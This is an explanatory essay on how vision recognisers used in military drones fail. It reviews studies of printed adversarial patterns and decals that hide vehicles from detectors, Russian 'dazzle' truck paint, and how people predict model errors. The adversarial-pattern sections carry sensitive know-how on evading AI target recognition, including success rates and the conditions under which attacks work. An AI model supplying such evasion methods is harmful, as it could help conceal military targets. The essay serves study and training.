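Such patterns can exist because a detector's score combines responses to many small features, such as fine textures and colour edges. Networks learn these features for the same reason that they learn backgrounds, but people mostly ignore them and recognise a truck by its overall shape. A pattern that disturbs many of these features at once can therefore change the score greatly while the truck still looks like a truck. When an image is altered digitally, the changes can be too slight for the eye to notice. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks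 on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, trace that finding to Szegedy and colleagues, whose altered images led networks to give wrong labels with high confidence. A printed pattern has to work in ink, in daylight and through a distant camera, so it is usually large and easy to see.

### Nets, dummies and patterns

An adversarial pattern deceives only the recognition software, not the trainee. A camouflage net hides a tank from both, and a dummy tank can deceive both. A scriptwriter is likely to think of nets and dummies first, partly because anyone can judge by eye whether they would work.

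*VFACamou* (2026) points out that people easily notice adversarial camouflage, which makes it hard to use in the field. The paper proposes printed clothing that blends into its surroundings and also lowers detection rates from drones. If this clothing works outside experiments, the operator would no longer easily see what the software missed.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, add that cheap, low-tech ways to hide vehicles and create decoys already exist. A computed pattern is worth the trouble only if it works better than these methods.

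### On the roof or around the car

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patterns on a car's roof with patterns on the ground around it. They retrained YOLOv3, a 2018 detector, on overhead photographs of cars. They assumed the attacker knew every detail of the detector, which is the worst case for the defender.

Woo and Lee first pasted the patterns into photographs and recorded how far the detector's objectness score fell. This score, from 0 to 1, is the network's estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object. For each car, they divided the fall in the score by the original score, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.18 would be a reduction of 80%. They then averaged the reductions over all the cars.

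Researchers cannot film the same instant outdoors both with and without a pattern, so they divide the average score over all frames with the pattern by the average over all frames without it. A lower ratio means a stronger effect, and 0.2 corresponds to a reduction of roughly 80%.

The outdoor figures in Woo and Lee's paper come from an earlier study by Du and colleagues. The table in Woo and Lee's paper cites that study, and the results and frame counts match, so both papers report the same outdoor experiment. Du and colleagues laid a sheet of paper about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof of a car, or put strips 3.2 metres long on the ground around it. They filmed from a building 40 metres above a side street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park, using three cars in all.

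| Position of the pattern | Average reduction on screen (Woo and Lee) | Same, with a random pattern | Score ratio in the side street (Du and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roof | 72.59% | 29.06% | 0.197–0.343 |
| Around the car | 85.51% | 20.65% | 0.429–0.748 |

On screen, the pattern around the car worked best, which is another sign that detectors use the ground near a vehicle as well as the vehicle itself. Outdoors, the roof pattern worked better, and in the side street it was almost as effective as it had been on screen. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips around the car, or a change of viewpoint, alter how the strips line up with it, whereas a roof pattern moves with the car.

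The results varied much more in the car park, where the roof patterns gave ratios of 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746 on the three cars. Whether the box disappears depends on the display's threshold as well as the ratio. At a ratio of 0.343, a car that normally scores 0.9 would score about 0.31, and a display with a threshold of 0.5 would not draw a box around it. At 0.746, the car would score about 0.67 and keep its box.

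Two things make these results look stronger than they are. First, Du and colleagues computed each pattern from photographs of the same street or car park, taken at the same height, so the attacker knew both the detector and the location. Second, covering a car with almost anything reduces the detector's accuracy to some extent. In Woo and Lee's on-screen test, mean average precision was 56.2% with no pattern, 20.0% with a random pattern on the roof and 6.0% with the computed one. The random pattern accounts for most of the loss on this measure, although Woo and Lee attribute it mainly to the computation.

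### A Jeep in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, had far less success. A drone filmed their Jeep Wrangler, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), as it drove around a desert property in California. They fixed printed patterns up to four feet square to the roof and laid others on the ground along the route. They had computed the patterns to cause false alarms inside them and to keep the detector from marking real objects nearby.

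The patterns worked on a computer, where they cut one detector's mean average precision from 0.45 to 0.00. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 0.27. In the desert footage, the researchers found no frame in which a printed pattern had the intended effect, and they concluded that the real-world threat may be overstated.

Scale is the most likely reason. When the researchers shrank one pattern to 89.5% of its size on the computer, the effect disappeared. Printing shrank the patterns much more. One would have been 48 metres wide at the scale of the satellite images it was based on, but the largest printed sheet was about 1.2 metres wide. Close-up phone photographs of the sheets did produce false alarms, so printing had not ruined the patterns. The experiment shows how badly a pattern can fail at the wrong size, but it is weak evidence about patterns prepared for the right size, like those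 of Du and colleagues.

### Decals that a printer can produce

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (September 2026), Shrestha, Mahima and Perera tried to design a decal that allowed for these physical limits. They restricted the two-metre decal to colours they had measured from a real printer, an area that fits on a flat vehicle panel, and detail coarse enough for an aerial camera to record. They then tested it in a simulated city on 2,534 views of a box truck and two pickups.

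They also tested an ordinary decal of the same size, a control that many studies omit. Four detectors lost 2.9% to 6.8% of the vehicles they had previously found when the vehicles carried a computed decal, and 1.1% to 4.9% when the vehicles carried the ordinary one. Computing the pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the losses, even though the researchers had full access to one of the detectors.

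The effect was larger on segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Results for one of these show how quickly distance and angle weaken a pattern:

- From nearly overhead, the decal succeeded on 69.1% of vehicles at heights of 19 to 30 metres and on 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres.
- Across all heights, it succeeded on 28.9% of vehicles within 10° of directly overhead and on none beyond 60°.

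For the physical test, the researchers put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated heights. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range, with and without the decal. This does not prove that the decals never work. If a decal has probability p of hiding the vehicle in each attempt, the probability of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹, which drops to 5% when p is 0.133. The researchers therefore give 13.3% as the upper limit on the success rate.

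This limit is too loose to rule out the 12.1% that the simulation predicted for views from nearly overhead. The 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and if only those count as independent trials, the same formula gives a limit of about 35%. The one success came at a simulated height below the test range, where the score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. Shrestha and colleagues warn against citing their limit for full-size vehicles outdoors.

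### How much of the weakness survives outdoors?

Adversarial patterns exploit a real weakness. When Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 simulated images, every decal defeated the segmentation network. A single decal designed for all vehicles and heights defeated it in 41.7% of the same images. An attacker in the field would need the second kind, because they can't choose the drone's height or angle. The side-street results show that a printed pattern can still work on real cars under the right conditions.

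Attacks are also usually weaker when the attacker doesn't know the model. Du and colleagues note that patterns computed for the second version of the YOLO detector transferred poorly to the third. In the simulated city, one segmentation network lost a net 15.2% of vehicles to a decal computed against it and 6.0% to a decal computed against a similar network. Keeping the model secret is not reliable protection, though, because the decal did the most harm to a network the researchers hadn't used to compute it. They caution that the share of vehicles this network found before the decal was applied was anomalous.

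A decal limited to the colours the printer could produce was less effective than one using a standard palette against two of the four detectors, but more effective against three of six segmentation networks.

Patterns that cover a whole vehicle should cope better with a change of angle than a flat sheet does. But *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes existing patterns of this kind as brittle when the view, light or weather changes, and reports only a modest improvement from its own. The physical evidence is also limited. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale models of an Audi for its real-world tests.

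On this evidence, an opponent who knew the detector and could predict the camera's height and angle might hide some vehicles from it. Nothing in these tests suggests that one printed pattern would hide a vehicle throughout a drone's approach. None of the tests used a full-size military vehicle, so the size of the effect in combat is unknown.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

The closest thing to combat use of these patterns appeared in photographs from around the start of June 2026. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with white stripes or leaf-like swirls over most of their surfaces, including the wheels, apparently to confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Newdick could not say how well the paint worked, and noted that infrared sensors might be less affected than ordinary cameras.

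The paint on these trucks looks improvised, and none of the reports shows that anybody computed it against a particular network. The trucks therefore do not prove that anyone has used an adversarial pattern in the strict sense. The paint could still confuse a detector through distribution shift, a mismatch between what the network sees and what it was trained on. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) quotes Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin, who explains that the paint makes a truck unlike the images in the network's training data. Russia had tried something similar by 2023, when satellite images showed tyres on the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said that many computer vision models struggle to recognise an aircraft with tyres on top.

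The protection may not last. Experts who spoke to Chapple for *Zebra Trucks* (2026) expected any vivid pattern to work only briefly, since developers can add pictures of it to the training data. Newdick suggests that a drone could even learn to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield has them. The stripes also make the trucks easier for people to see, and people are still involved in drone strikes. RNL's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's laboratory, notes that remote operators still fly the battlefield drones, and Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology platform, says that a human always authorises a strike.

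### A truck with no box

When a pattern works, the operator sees a conspicuously patterned truck in the open, with boxes drawn around the vehicles on either side of it but not around the truck. A box around the truck may also come and go. In the successful cases that Shrestha and colleagues illustrate, the decal left the score between 0.42 and 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5, so a slight change of height or angle could bring the box back.

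A scriptwriter could imitate this failure by deleting the box around a vehicle, but choosing the right vehicle would be harder. The misses in the experiment by Monfort and colleagues were random, whereas an opponent would choose which vehicles to cover, presumably starting with the most valuable.

Whether the operator notices the painted truck also depends on how they work. Someone who searches the whole image has a good chance of seeing it. But the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses, can pick out targets for its operator to confirm or adjust, and one person can supervise several of the drones at once. An operator who only checks the software's suggestions may never look at the truck, because it isn't among them.

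## How do a model's errors differ from errors a trainer would write?

Whoever scripts a failure has to choose which object the software gets wrong, what wrong answer it gives and how confident it appears. Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, asked ten design students to make these choices while imitating an image recogniser in a smart kitchen worktop. All had already used machine learning in a project. A video showed someone adding twelve ingredients to bowls, one at a time. For each ingredient, the student set a confidence score and sent either the correct name or one of four errors: a similar object (salt for sugar), an unrelated object (a carrot for sugar), something else in the picture, or no answer at all.

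For errors, the students mostly chose similar objects. They hardly ever sent an unrelated one, although it took only a click, and they said that doing so felt unnatural. They gave wrong answers for coconut oil 85% of the time, against an average of 32% for the other ingredients. One student explained that they had never used coconut oil and weren't sure what it looked like. The students also gave higher confidence scores to correct answers than to errors, and some expected the software to detect when it was making a mistake.

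Ten students from one design faculty are a small sample, and military instructors know far more about vehicles than these students knew about coconut oil. But the students had trained models themselves and still wrote errors that a person might make. Jansen and Colombo suggest that the program could assign the errors at random instead. That would produce more unrelated answers, but the errors would no longer depend on the image, as happened when Monfort and colleagues placed errors at random in their experiment.

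Invented errors are common in research too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept an AI's correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Seven of them simulated the AI, so participants could respond only to errors that researchers had designed, and those results may not carry over to a trained model.

The errors a trainer writes can differ from a model's own errors in whether they depend on the scene, cluster together, come with low confidence scores, and occur on images that people find hard.

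### Errors that depend on the scene

A trained network's error rate varies with what the image contains. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained detectors to find small drones in thermal video. Even the best detector missed more than 40% of the drones. Misses were more common when the drone was very small, when the background was urban and cluttered, and during thermal crossover, when a target nearly disappears because its temperature is so close to that of its background.

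Lenhard and colleagues found that the choice of training images affected performance more than the detector's version or size did. Retraining on different images could therefore change the errors an operator sees, even if the software keeps its name. They also warn that a detector could learn to rely on timestamps and aiming marks burned into thermal footage, and few scriptwriters would think to include an error caused by such marks.

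Whether a recogniser's errors depend on the scene matters to an operator. In an invented example, two recognisers each make 30 errors in 200 detections, with one detection per scene. Recogniser A is equally likely to err in any scene, while recogniser B makes most of its errors in scenes unlike its training data.

| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in 160 familiar scenes | 24 (15%) | 8 (5%) |
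| Errors in 40 unfamiliar scenes | 6 (15%) | 22 (55%) |
| Total errors | 30 (15%) | 30 (15%) |

Suppose an operator has time to inspect the detections in only 40 scenes but spots every error among them. Inspecting the 40 unfamiliar scenes would catch about 6 of A's errors and 22 of B's. Inspecting 40 scenes at random would catch about 6 errors from either recogniser. Knowing which scenes are unfamiliar therefore helps the operator catch about 16 more errors with B, but no more with A.

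Nothing in the scene helps an operator predict recogniser A's errors. An operator who practises with A, then works with B and still expects about one detection in seven to be wrong whatever the scene, will be too suspicious in scenes familiar to the network and much too trusting in unfamiliar ones. A trainer could write a script that behaves like B, but would first need to know which scenes are unfamiliar to the network.

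### Errors that come in runs

Recogniser B also produces long runs of errors. If errors are independent within each kind of scene, the chance that five detections in a row are all wrong in unfamiliar scenes is:

- For A, 0.15⁵ ≈ 0.00008, or about 1 in 13,000.
- For B, 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05, or about 1 in 20.

An operator might never see such a run from A. With B, one could easily happen on the first morning in a new area.

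Assuming that errors are independent probably makes runs of them look rarer than they are. Successive video frames show nearly the same thing, so whatever caused an error in one frame is usually still there in the next. The 2020 paper *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* makes this point about self-driving cars and recommends treating errors as a time series, because causes such as glare and shadow change over time.

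Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, illustrate the difference with two cars on a road. The software loses the first car often but briefly, and the second for one long stretch. They consider the long gap somewhat more dangerous, although standard accuracy measures don't account for timing. An operator may also find the long gap harder to notice, because it looks like empty ground, while a box that flickers on and off still shows that something is there.

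A wrong label can be as persistent as a correct one. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) describes a network that had learned a shortcut and failed by "stably emitting the same wrong answer", which the paper argues is worse than no output. An operator who expects mistakes to look unstable could assume that a steady label is right.

### Does the confidence score give warning?

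The students in the kitchen experiment were partly right to give errors lower scores, because confidence often goes with accuracy on images that resemble the training data. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, tested thirteen classifiers on tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, such as ships, horses and trucks. The classifiers' accuracy rose with their confidence. Replacing low-confidence answers with one person's answers raised every classifier's accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, although that person was less accurate overall than any of the classifiers.

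However, the warning is far from complete. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, trained a second program to spot a network's errors from the scores it gave each class. On web photographs of cats and dogs, only 62% of the answers the program flagged were wrong.

A model's confidence can be much less reliable when conditions change. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, gave a military example in 2021 when he spoke about an experimental program for recognising missiles. Defense One first reported his remark in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Air & Space Forces Magazine repeated the story, crediting Defense One, in its news digest of 13 December, *Ukraine defense* (2021).

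According to Defense One, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

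The remark is useful as an illustration but weak as a measurement. The report does not give the number of images, the accuracy before the change or how confidence was measured. The 90% could be an average score or the share of answers with a high score. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from the report how much each contributed. A large effect from the angle alone would still fit Shaya's radar results.

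If the program's average score really was 0.9 while three-quarters of its answers were wrong, an operator could not have fixed the problem by raising the display threshold. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* reports the same problem with its own network, where a higher threshold removed correct detections along with incorrect ones.

The score can also hide a target that the network has found. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) reports on a drone detector that uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. The paper sorts nearly all of the detector's 15,215 misses by cause:

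- In 67.6%, the network put a box in the right place but gave it a score below the threshold.
- In 21.7%, the box overlapped the drone too little to count.
- In 8.7%, the step that removes duplicate boxes deleted the right one.
- In 2.0%, there was no box near the drone, and the camera had recorded no activity there.

In about two-thirds of the misses, the system had a good box and discarded it. The operator would see the same empty patch of screen as if the network had found nothing. A lower threshold would recover some of these drones but, as usual, cause more false alarms.

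### Do networks err on the images that people find hard?

The students assumed that unfamiliar ingredients would be hard for the machine because they were hard for people. Researchers test this assumption with a measure called error consistency, which is how far two observers err on the same inputs, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. They use a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

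Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. If their accuracies are p and q, the agreement expected by chance is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A kappa of 0 means they share no more errors than expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they err on exactly the same images.

For example, suppose a person and a recogniser each label 100 images and each get 80 right. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa then depends on how many errors they share:

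| Images both get wrong | Images both get right | Observed agreement | Kappa | Recogniser's errors that the person gets right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 | 16 of 20 |
| 10 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 10 of 20 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 of 20 |

In the middle row, for instance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

When kappa is low, an operator who looks at every image can recognise most of the objects that the software gets wrong. An operator who looks closely only at difficult images is likely to miss many of the software's errors, because most of them occur in other images.

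*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced this use of kappa for comparing people with neural networks. In one of its tests, people and networks named objects in pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. ResNet-50, a widely used network, and a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system made errors much like each other's but very little like people's. Kappa was 0.711 between the two networks, 0.331 between people, and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50.

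Part of that gap may come from differences in accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) makes this criticism, and another test by Geirhos and colleagues illustrates it. On black silhouettes of objects, people averaged 75% accuracy and networks 54%. Even if the networks had failed on every silhouette that people got wrong, they would also have failed on another 21% that people got right, so agreement could not have exceeded 79%. Chance agreement was 52%, so kappa could not have exceeded (0.79 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.56.

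Liu and colleagues studied classifiers that had learned from labels people supplied, including people's mistakes. The classifiers were 84.5% to 90.0% accurate, slightly better than the people, who were about 82% accurate. The classifiers tended to share mistakes with one another but not with people, even when they learned from different people's labels or had different network designs.

Images that people labeled slowly or disagreed on were also hard for the models, but images that were hard for the models were only slightly harder for people. A script that puts errors on hard-to-see objects would therefore imitate some of a model's errors but miss many that occur on images people find easy. The test used tiny everyday photographs, and some of the human errors were probably carelessness, so the size of the effect could be quite different with trained operators and military imagery.

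### Do newer models err more like people?

Some of a model's errors do differ from those a trainer would write, at least on some tasks. *LAION-C* (2025), a test built from heavily distorted images, found a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and various vision models. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment with blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded pictures. It grouped the distortions by how much each one reduced human accuracy, to compare people and models at similar levels of difficulty.

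Models trained on both images and text made the most humanlike errors, but none agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Convolutional networks, which build their answer from small patches of the image, made errors fairly similar to people's under moderate distortion. Under severe blur or noise, their error consistency with people fell almost to zero. This could matter for target recognition because distant objects often look blurred. YOLOv8, one of the detectors that Lenhard and colleagues tested, is a convolutional network. But Xu and colleagues tested classifiers on everyday objects, so the result may not apply to a detector trained on blurred targets.

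The most human-like results so far come from *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), which compared 45 models with ten people on 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the average kappa between two people, 0.489. All four were commercial models that their developers do not release for others to run. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa, and the strongest models scored between 0.54 and 0.59. The median kappa of the other 30 was 78% of the human level.

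At least for silhouettes, this result supersedes Xu and colleagues' conclusion that no model approaches human agreement. The two studies tested different models, and the older networks in the 2020 experiments had also come closer to people on silhouettes than on the other altered images. The estimates are uncertain because they are based on only 80 pictures. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that every vision model makes errors unlike those people make.

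It is less clear what this means for a recogniser in a vehicle or drone, which may be a much smaller and more specialised network. Training method seems to matter as well as size. In Athreya and Malladi's results, the two networks with the lowest kappas on silhouettes had learned by filling in hidden parts of images. The radar model SARATR-X learned in a similar way, but nobody has compared its errors with those of radar analysts.

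### What scripts get right

Many real errors are easy for a person to understand. *EFSI-DETR* (2026), which describes a detector for drone footage, reports trouble with targets only a few pixels across, objects hidden behind others, and crowded scenes. *UAV-DETR* (2026) shows a drone detector marking birds as drones and missing drones that blend into the background. A trainer could script all of these without knowing anything about neural networks.

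Simple scripts also cover the main types of error. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) estimates that missed objects reduce a detector's mean average precision on drone photographs by 10.2 percentage points and marks on the background reduce it by 6.4, the two largest reductions from any type of error. The unmarked tanks and marked houses in the experiment by Monfort and colleagues correspond to these two types, so they were the right ones to practise.

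Scripts need not place errors at random. Piazzoni and colleagues built a perception error model for driving simulators, which converts the true list of nearby objects into the list the car's software would have produced, with some objects missing or in the wrong place. They fitted this model to recorded driving data, but wrote earlier versions by hand. An instructor could similarly script errors that depend on the scene and come in runs, by making misses more likely for vehicles that are distant, small or behind cover, and by making each miss last several seconds.

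Published failure cases may make real errors look more understandable than they are. Authors usually choose a few pictures to illustrate a weakness, and those with an obvious explanation illustrate it better. *SparseVoxelDet* avoided this by setting a rule for choosing its examples before anyone looked at the images, but most papers give no such rule.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates roughly counted understandable and strange errors. Their network made 4,280 errors on 18,500 photographs of cats and dogs. In 1,843 of them, or 43%, it confused a cat with a dog, which the researchers call a "non-human" error. In the rest it confused two breeds of the same animal, as a person might. The division is crude because the researchers sorted the errors by label and did not check whether people would have made the same mistakes, as they might if a cat were badly lit.

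The proportion for a military recogniser could be very different, and it would change with the scene. A script based on size, distance and cover could prepare operators for errors on a tank half hidden by trees. It would not reproduce the errors of the radar networks that misidentified vehicles when the ground changed, because those networks could misidentify even a large vehicle in the open.

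## Can people predict when a recogniser will be wrong?

An operator who can't check every box has to guess which ones are likely to be wrong, and people tend to guess by asking what they would find difficult themselves. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, calls this habit cognitive anthropomorphism, the expectation that an AI system's intelligence has the same nature as a person's. With a recogniser, this means assuming that it is likely to be wrong about the targets a person would find hard to recognise.

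### When the assumption works and when it misleads

The assumption holds for some images, since a tiny or half-hidden tank is hard for both people and networks to recognise. It is misleading when error consistency is low, because many of a network's errors then fall on images that people find easy.

Mueller compares decades of research on human categorisation with the behaviour of image classifiers. People rely heavily on an object's three-dimensional shape, so they usually recognise it when it is rotated, moved to an odd background or reduced to an outline. Any of these changes can impair a classifier. Blur may matter most for target recognition. It can severely impair a classifier, but people take in the overall shape first, so they can tell that a blurred form is a person even when they can't guess the person's age. Mueller was describing the systems of 2020, and these differences probably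 apply more to a small recogniser on a drone than to the newest commercial models, some of which now make errors much like people's on silhouettes.

A very specific label can also mislead. Many classifiers trained on a standard set of 1,000 categories can output more than a hundred breeds of dog but not simply "dog". Such a classifier must give a breed even for a dog unlike any in its training data, and a label like "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" suggests expert knowledge of dogs. A recogniser that can output only vehicle types would give the same impression of expertise.

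The assumption can also make people too suspicious. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* shows photographs that at most one person in six named correctly but were relatively easy for classifiers. An operator who saw such an image might overrule a correct label.

People assume that AI will do worse on questions that people find hard, even where this has no basis. In *Human Learning about AI Performance*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave ChatGPT 414 questions from a standardised school maths test. It got 82% right, against 67% for people, and its success had no relation to how hard people found a question. The researchers then asked 911 participants to predict its performance. Their average prediction was 80%, close to the actual score, but they overestimated its performance on questions that people find easy and underestimated it on those that people find hard, so their predictions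 explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's performance. Another group's predictions of how people would do explained 39% of the variation in people's performance.

School maths is very different from target recognition, and chatbots have improved greatly since then. Still, these participants knew how often the machine would fail but had almost no idea which problems it would get wrong. An operator with only that knowledge would struggle to decide which boxes to check.

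*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern with photographs. Each of 76 people saw about 150 pictures and predicted which of two labels the network ResNet-50 had chosen. They predicted 85% of its correct answers but only 33% of its mistakes, where random guessing would have predicted 50% of each. In one example, the network labelled a barn as a flagpole. Someone who sees a barn and assumes the network does too will wrongly predict "barn".

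Participants had some sense of when the network would fail. They predicted a wrong label 33% of the time when the network was wrong and 15% of the time when it was right. But they strongly favoured the answer they would have given themselves, even though the network got two-thirds of the pictures wrong. They received no feedback after each picture, so they had no way to discover how often the network was wrong.

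### Does feedback help?

The evidence that practice with feedback improves people's predictions is weak. Bos, Glasgow and colleagues asked people to predict an image classifier's performance in *Mental models of AI-based systems*, published in the 2019 proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that shares two authors with the first study, reports that those participants did not get better over several trials. People also tended to assume that the classifier saw images as they did.

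A score for such predictions means little without the classifier's accuracy, because always predicting success gives a score equal to that accuracy. The follow-up by Glasgow and colleagues allows this comparison. They recruited 149 people online and showed them 60 photographs, some of baseball and the rest mostly of other sports. Participants predicted whether a classifier would label each one as baseball, then saw its actual answer. In every block of 20 photographs, the classifier was right about 14.

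After the first block, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, the images closest to it on a map of the features that the classifier extracts. These gave a rough idea of which images the classifier represented similarly. Many of the neighbours belonged to the other category.

| Block | Correct predictions, photograph only | Correct predictions, group shown neighbours from block two | Score for always predicting success |
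| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.0 of 20 | 12.3 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 2 | 13.4 of 20 | 13.9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 3 | 12.8 of 20 | 14.3 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The neighbours helped, and the difference in the last block was much too large to be due to chance. But even in that block, the group with neighbours only just beat a rule that requires no thought, and people without neighbours never matched it.

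That comparison is slightly unfair to the participants. Always predicting success scores 14 but catches none of the six errors. Someone who caught four of the errors and wrongly doubted four of the fourteen correct answers would also score 14, and would be far more useful as a check on the software. Glasgow and colleagues report total scores, which do not distinguish between these two cases.

Some participants worked out what the classifier was using. One who did well wrote that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves. The same kind of shortcut misleads vehicle recognisers, and this participant found it within 60 pictures. Another wrote that only their own confusion had changed during the experiment.

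The neighbours also had a cost that I find more worrying than the small gain is encouraging.

Before the neighbours appeared, this group named 98.9% of the photographs correctly themselves. Afterwards they named 92.4% and then 93.4% correctly, while the other group stayed at about 98%. Seeing what the software grouped together seems to have changed what people saw in the photograph. An operator provides a second opinion, so an aid that pulls that opinion towards the machine's could do harm.

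Mueller suggests teaching users the system's limits directly. The trainer would find out where the system's behaviour departs from what users expect, then show them examples from around that boundary. This would also show users how the system fails, whereas ordinary instruction concentrates on what it can do. The idea is reasonable, but Mueller reports no trial of it.

### Photographs that fool networks

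The results are more encouraging for natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that fool networks. Researchers find them by collecting photographs and keeping the ones a network gets wrong, whereas the printed patterns on vehicles are computed. *Natural Adversarial Examples* introduced a well-known collection on which an older network, DenseNet-121, was right about 2% of the time. The images also fooled networks that weren't used to select them.

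Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, used such photographs in five experiments with people who had no special knowledge of AI. In the first, participants accurately predicted which images machines would misclassify. In the next three, participants could also anticipate how a machine would go wrong, such as by calling a bird casting a shadow a sundial, or a beach umbrella made of straw a broom. Someone could pass the first test just by picking the odder picture, but that wouldn't be enough to predict a specific wrong label.

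These four experiments asked participants to choose between two options. The fifth experiment in *When will AI misclassify?* showed the images one at a time in a continuous stream, which is closer to an operator's work, and people could still anticipate the errors.

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, found that people did much worse with the same kind of photograph. Participants chose between the network's wrong label and the true one, and without help they predicted only about 26% of the errors. The difference is probably due to the question they were asked. People can often tell which of two photographs a machine is more likely to get wrong, or what it might mistake an umbrella for. But when the true label is one of the options, they usually don't believe that the machine will reject an answer that looks obvious to them.

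### Can people decipher adversarial images?

Researchers have had a similar argument about images made to fool a network. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with 1,800 people online. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and, in most of the experiments, asked them to guess those answers. Some pictures were abstract patterns that a network had labelled as objects, such as a golden blob labelled a bagel. Others were altered digits, photographs with a small disruptive patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading texture.

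Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the percentage of participants who did better than chance, which was at least 81% in every experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement with the machine | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
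| Abstract pattern, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, eight images to choose from | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit, nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photograph with a patch, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Textured 3D object, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

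The third row shows how far the two measures can differ. Someone guessing among 48 labels for 48 images would match the machine about once. Zhou and Firestone counted participants as above chance if they had two or more matches, and also counted half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of participants would pass this test by guessing at random. In the experiment 88% passed, so people were not simply guessing. But in this experiment and a near-identical one, none of the 335 participants chose the machine's label for even half of the images.

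Agreement also depended on which wrong answers people were offered. One pattern contains a fluorescent orange curve, and a network labels it "volcano" with over 99% confidence. If the other labels are random, "volcano" may be the only one that suits an orange curve. Dujmović and colleagues replaced the random labels with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also suit it. Across ten patterns relabelled this way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time on average, against 49.8% with random labels and 25% for guessing. The researchers also generated their own static-like images, and people did no better than chance on them.

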